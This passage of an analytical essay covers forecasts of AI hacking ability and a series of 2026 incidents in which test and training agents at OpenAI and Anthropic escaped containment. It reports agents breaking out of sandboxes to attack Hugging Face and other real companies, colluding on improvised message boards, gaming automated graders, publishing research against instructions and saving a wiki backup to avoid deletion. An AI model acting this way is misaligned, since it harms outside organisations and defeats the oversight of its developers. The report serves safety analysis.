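AISI had checked that its February estimate of the doubling time did not depend on any one model. Whichever model it left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate still failed to predict the next two models, and AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend. AISI warned that its curve "is not a future prediction".

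AISI's test also had too few long tasks for the newest models. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight or more. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can complete. The published figures therefore understate what someone with a larger token budget could get from a model, and an increase in the token budget could look like a rise in ability.

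METR has the same difficulty with its better-known chart of software tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the task length at which each model succeeds 50% of the time: 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's range for the last figure is 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are almost four doublings apart, or some 15 months of progress if the length doubles every four months. A forecaster starting from such an estimate cannot tell whether a given threshold is a year away or has already been passed.

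The range is wide because METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest. In May 2026 METR added Mythos Preview to the chart and stated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks and concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

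Task length may be a poor measure to extrapolate from. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's time-horizon chart doesn't mean the underlying ability has grown at a steady rate, so there is less reason to expect the line to continue.

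### How people's forecasts have fared

People who used judgement instead of a formula have mostly expected too little progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts a contest in mid-2021 in which Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Their predictions were too low. In his next contest, for 2023, the forecasters knew how far off they had been and still predicted too little progress, and machine learning experts did worse than they did.

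Past scores on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, were even more misleading. OpenAI's models scored 0% in 2020 (GPT-3) and 5% in 2024 (GPT-4o), and many people expected meaningful progress to take years. In December 2024, the company's o3 scored 87.5%.

A company can allow for forecasts that always underestimate AI abilities by acting earlier than they suggest, but some forecasts overestimate them. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. He writes that the length of tasks AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Witkin had objected in January, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR's tasks were unrealistic, partly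 because a computer has to be able to score them, and that METR had timed a small and biased sample of people.

METR's November update partly supports them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, progress remained exponential on some abilities, but models stayed weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

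This criticism is weaker for hacking than for most work. A computer can check whether an intrusion succeeded, so a model can practise hacking in training much as it practises coding and mathematics. Planning a biological attack involves more judgement and slow laboratory work, so the same charts probably overstate that danger.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI has one test that allows a direct check on how well partial scores predict full success. It built a simulated company network and divided a full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours, into 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and that Mythos Preview, announced in April, averaged 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

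A count of finished attacks alone would have shown a rise from zero to three in ten. Opus 4.6 was already halfway through the attack, which a count of completed steps would have shown. But a forecast based on those 16 steps would also have needed an assumption about how hard the steps are.

The simplest assumption is that all 32 steps are equally hard and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The chance of finishing is then the chance of passing one step, raised to the 32nd power. The table shows what this implies for each model. The middle two columns are calculations from AISI's averages.

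| Model | Average steps completed | Implied success per step | Implied finishes in 10 attempts | Actual finishes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 97.6% | 4.6 | 3 |

On this assumption, Opus 4.6 should already have finished about one attempt in five, and halving its errors per step would more than double that rate. The forecast would have erred on the safe side by being too pessimistic, and a company that acted on it would have been prepared for Mythos Preview.

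The assumption that every step is equally hard is still wrong, and the error affects the forecast. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 steps, and the three finished attempts account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged just under 18, barely further than Opus 4.6's average of 16. If the steps were equally hard, the failed attempts would have ended earlier, at about 13. The pattern looks more like an obstacle somewhere past the middle that stopped most attempts. If so, the average could have stayed at 16 for several more models, or the next model could have finished, and nobody could have told which from the average alone.

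Later results add to the uncertainty. AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second, previously unsolved simulated attack in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in 3 of 10. The difference between three and six may be partly luck, since a model with a 45% success rate would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The second simulation is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. AISI notes that its estimates can change notably without the release of a new model.

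Sceptics doubted that Mythos Preview was a leap. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence noted their argument that GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of hacking tests. If two companies reached the same level at about the same time, general progress is a more likely cause than a surprise within one training run, and broad measures can forecast general progress. The simulations are also easier than real attacks, because their networks have no active defenders and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms.

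Human experts already knew the steps in this task, so Barak's worry that nobody can divide a task into steps before a model has completed it did not apply. Experts may also know the steps involved in other dangers that people have long studied. Timing was the larger problem, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and its staff began using Mythos Preview internally the same month. An outsider who correctly read the warning in Opus 4.6's partial scores would have been forecasting a model that already existed.

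## What has gone wrong before release

In 2023, critics of release tests relied mostly on hypothetical scenarios, because they had almost no examples of unreleased models harming anyone outside the company that built them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several such cases, most of which happened during the companies' own tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measures whether an AI agent can exploit flaws in software. In July 2026 OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold to customers, and on a research model that only a few staff used and that it never intended to release. OpenAI explained in a technical report in August that it had turned off the usual safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability. It had designed the test environment to keep the agents off the internet.

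Some of the agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and ran their own commands on 41 of its production workers (processes that serve datasets to users). They copied login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also misused customer accounts at two other companies. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

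Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then studied what the agents had done. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found one another on an improvised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

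OpenAI says the agents were looking online for the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could get it to accept a false solution. On either account, much of the trouble came from tasks that the agents could not do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved.

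Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the company. Shepparton News' *OpenAI's network was hacked by its own rogue AI agents* describes two incidents that day in which agents hacked OpenAI's infrastructure, one of them involving agents that ran on a different unreleased model. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and linked the agents to the break-in, 12 days after agents had first reached the internet.

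### Warning signs in training

Similar behaviour had begun in training two months earlier. On 8 May an agent tried to reach the internet because its task depended on files that OpenAI had unintentionally made unavailable to it. It failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an OpenAI team had noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents' behaviour during an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

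Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to act on several signs. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. During the run, agents had probed off-limits parts of the system more and more often. They had sent unauthorised messages to one another at a roughly constant rate, but the messages had become more serious. Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. For example, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it exactly and earned a high score, which strengthened the habit. Stix and colleagues had described this mechanism in 2025, in a scenario where a system learns to get around obstacles because doing so succeeds,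 although that system went on to hide its actions from its developer. OpenAI found that its agents had tried to deceive the automated graders, but saw little sign that they had tried to deceive human reviewers.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this account of the earlier months. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, but their investigation did not cover the training incidents or OpenAI's handling of the alerts. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could remove confidential information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the large amount of material. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI's account of its own missed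 warnings is still fairly credible, because the company had little reason to invent them.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. These six runs made up three incidents, because four of them affected the same company.

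The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. Its fictional target had the same name as a real company, and in four runs the model broke into the real company's systems. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued.

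Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in its reasoning, the model had noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

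An unnamed research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it inferred that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic suggested that more advanced models may respond better to evidence that a target is real, but cautioned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, at least 12 weeks before Anthropic found them on 24 July. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account had not noticed anything.

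### A model in internal use

OpenAI's long-running model, whose failures during internal use led the company to build new tests, also affected people outside OpenAI. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's rules asked for results on the public site GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour getting out of its isolated environment and posted its results on GitHub.

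OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record-breaking entries credited it. The practical harm was small, but an unreleased model had made its developer's research public, and the developer could not take it back. Ladish and Heim had worried in 2022 that attackers would steal such research, but no attacker was involved here.

OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it with closer monitoring. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards missed only minor incidents, including an attempt by the model to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason. On 20 July, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since restoring access. The same day, it traced the Hugging Face break-in to agents it was testing and had monitored less successfully.

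### The training run of 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent's task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post, and that its search tool was returning unrelated results. The agent contacted a public chatbot, asked for the capital of France as a test, and then sent 18 more questions, mostly about the clues. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) identifies the model as an internal research model.

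The questions were harmless, but OpenAI's safety case for the training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was false. The monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically, as OpenAI had intended it to, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

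OpenAI had announced a rule for such situations a month earlier. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that staff had to pause the run immediately if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. In September they took about five times as long.

This incident weakens the argument for relying on safety cases. They depend on the developer being right about its own security, though they may not require a forecast of the model's abilities.

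### The pauses

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work on the family of research models behind the Hugging Face attack and locked down their weights. Two days later it stopped training and running the model itself and others derived from it. It also paused some of its other training for two weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) attributes the company's wider safety effort to the attack and to the abilities of Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released.

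OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, after that month's incident. The pause covered all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. According to Business Standard, it would last until OpenAI had confirmed that agents could no longer get out the same way and had tested its security further. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved in the incident, although its scoring had already penalised the behaviour.

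Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a developer pause training when a test gives a bad result, but these pauses followed actual incidents instead. OpenAI's first pause lasted only two weeks, which makes a pause look fairly manageable, but it did not prevent the September incident.

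The weights also still exist during a pause, as METR had pointed out, and OpenAI had to move its research model's checkpoints to restricted storage. In their accounts of the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic describe the loss of credentials, code and data, but not of weights. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out. These cases do not directly test the argument that someone could steal an unreleased model, but they show that agents could gain administrator control of part of a leading developer's research systems, which an outside thief would also want.

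### Released models and gaps in the record

Harm by a model that a company has already released does not show that release tests come too late. The table marks these cases.

| Case | Stage | Had the company already released the model? | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Testing | Main model no, GPT-5.6 Sol yes | Hugging Face |
| Attacks on OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Testing | No, in at least one of the two | OpenAI's monitoring |
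| Anthropic: real company with the fictional name | Testing | Unclear (Opus 4.7) | Anthropic's review |
| Anthropic: malicious package | Testing | Unclear (Mythos 5) | Anthropic's review |
| Anthropic: company's application | Testing | No | Anthropic's review |
| Research posted on GitHub | Internal use | No | OpenAI |
| Questions to a chatbot, 20 September | Training | No | OpenAI's monitoring |
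| Messages on a German wiki, June 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Outside researchers |
| AISI's tests, disclosed in August | Testing by AISI | Yes (GPT-5.6 Sol) | AISI |

The last row is not evidence for the argument about timing. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the live internet while AISI was testing it, and that nobody had clearly told the agents what they were allowed to do with their internet access.

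The German wiki incident is harder to classify. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes agents that used a public wiki to store information and exchange messages. When the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup with a name beginning "ZZZ". OpenAI acknowledged the incident after outsiders reported it. According to CTech, OpenAI also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment during training, evaluation and deployment.

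Without such a standard, the known cases are only a minimum. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens more unauthorised actions by agents it was testing. Some affected US and Australian government websites, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. The research firm Transluce AI said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not answered Fortune's questions about this. Anthropic found its own breaches only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look for them, so companies that have not looked may have similar incidents in their records.

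None of the known harm comes close to the extreme risks that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. The argument about timing depends on a model being able to harm outsiders before its release, and the cases show that this can happen. They provide little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Whether anyone had forecast the abilities

The Hugging Face attack depended on a kind of ability that people had already anticipated. OpenAI was running ExploitGym because it thought its models might be good at hacking, and AISI had been plotting the growth of such abilities for months. Mythos Preview had already completed AISI's simulated takeover of a company network, though the network had no active defenders. The Hugging Face attack succeeded against a real company, which detected the intrusion only after it had happened. Anthropic's incidents required even less ability, because its models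 used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, and did not exploit any complex flaws.

The research model did most of the damage in the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated part of it. The two models were about the same size, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be more persistent and better at working with other agents. The difference between them came from this training and not from size, so it was not emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense. A test schedule based on effective compute could miss such a difference, just as it could miss a change in training data.

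The agents' cooperation was the least expected part of the attack. OpenAI had trained its models to delegate work through an official tool, and believes this led them to look for other agents even when the tool was unavailable. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached separately, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An evaluation that scores one agent at a time would underestimate what such a group can do. Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

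Her surprise is some evidence that outside experts had not predicted this behaviour. OpenAI could have predicted it more easily, because its agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. The clearest failure was that the company did not act on what its staff had seen, and better forecasting would not have corrected that.

Hacking tests may also give a misleading picture of where the behaviour comes from, because agents cheated on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Ladish, now at Palisade Research, told reporters that this was more worrying, just as a pupil who cheats in every class is more worrying than one who cheats only in computing. If he is right, developers have to measure a model's tendency to break rules when a task is difficult, as well as its dangerous capabilities.

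### When the test causes the harm

Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that evaluations could expose a model to the outside world. OpenAI's choices in July increased that exposure, though for a good reason: it wanted to find out how much the models could do. It removed the models' safeguards, launched tens of thousands of agents and let some of them reason for much longer than its products for customers allow. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

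In later experiments, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. These results are preliminary and come from a company with a product to sell, but they suggest that the version under test was much more dangerous than the one customers used. Stix and colleagues had expected this of models inside a company. Anthropic likewise concluded that its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

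Testing more often therefore risks more breaches, besides taking more of the evaluators' time. If breaches keep occurring in one test run out of 23,500, a company that doubles its runs can expect twice as many. The rate could fall, though, because Anthropic's breaches came from an error that it can correct, and tests without safeguards are as dangerous just before release as in the middle of training. Avoiding tests would not remove the problem, since the first attempt in May and the September incident both occurred during ordinary training, when OpenAI was not testing for dangerous capabilities.

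Anthropic now thinks evaluation environments should meet the same security standards as any other system that runs its models. Meeting those standards would make each test slower and more expensive, and so harder to run at every doubling of computation.

### Failures of containment

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had given its models false information and an open internet connection, and told them to break into something. On this reading, the remedy is ordinary security work, which has little to do with forecasting abilities or when tests are run. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Tech Policy Press' *The real lesson of OpenAI's rogue agent isn't alignment* argues that companies will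 have to secure AI agents together, as they have secured the internet.

The explanation fits Anthropic's cases better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not have to get past any barrier to reach the internet, though Opus 4.7 continued after it had identified the target as real in its reasoning. OpenAI had put up barriers, and its agents got through them repeatedly, even after repairs in early July and a larger set of improvements in August. OpenAI treated the July attack as a failure of both security and alignment.

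The independent investigators reached a similar view. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think that better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, a company needs some forecast of a model's abilities before a run begins, so that it knows how strong to make its barriers. If the failures were only configuration mistakes, careful engineering could prevent most of them without such a forecast. In either case, pre-release testing did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents attacked it during such a test.
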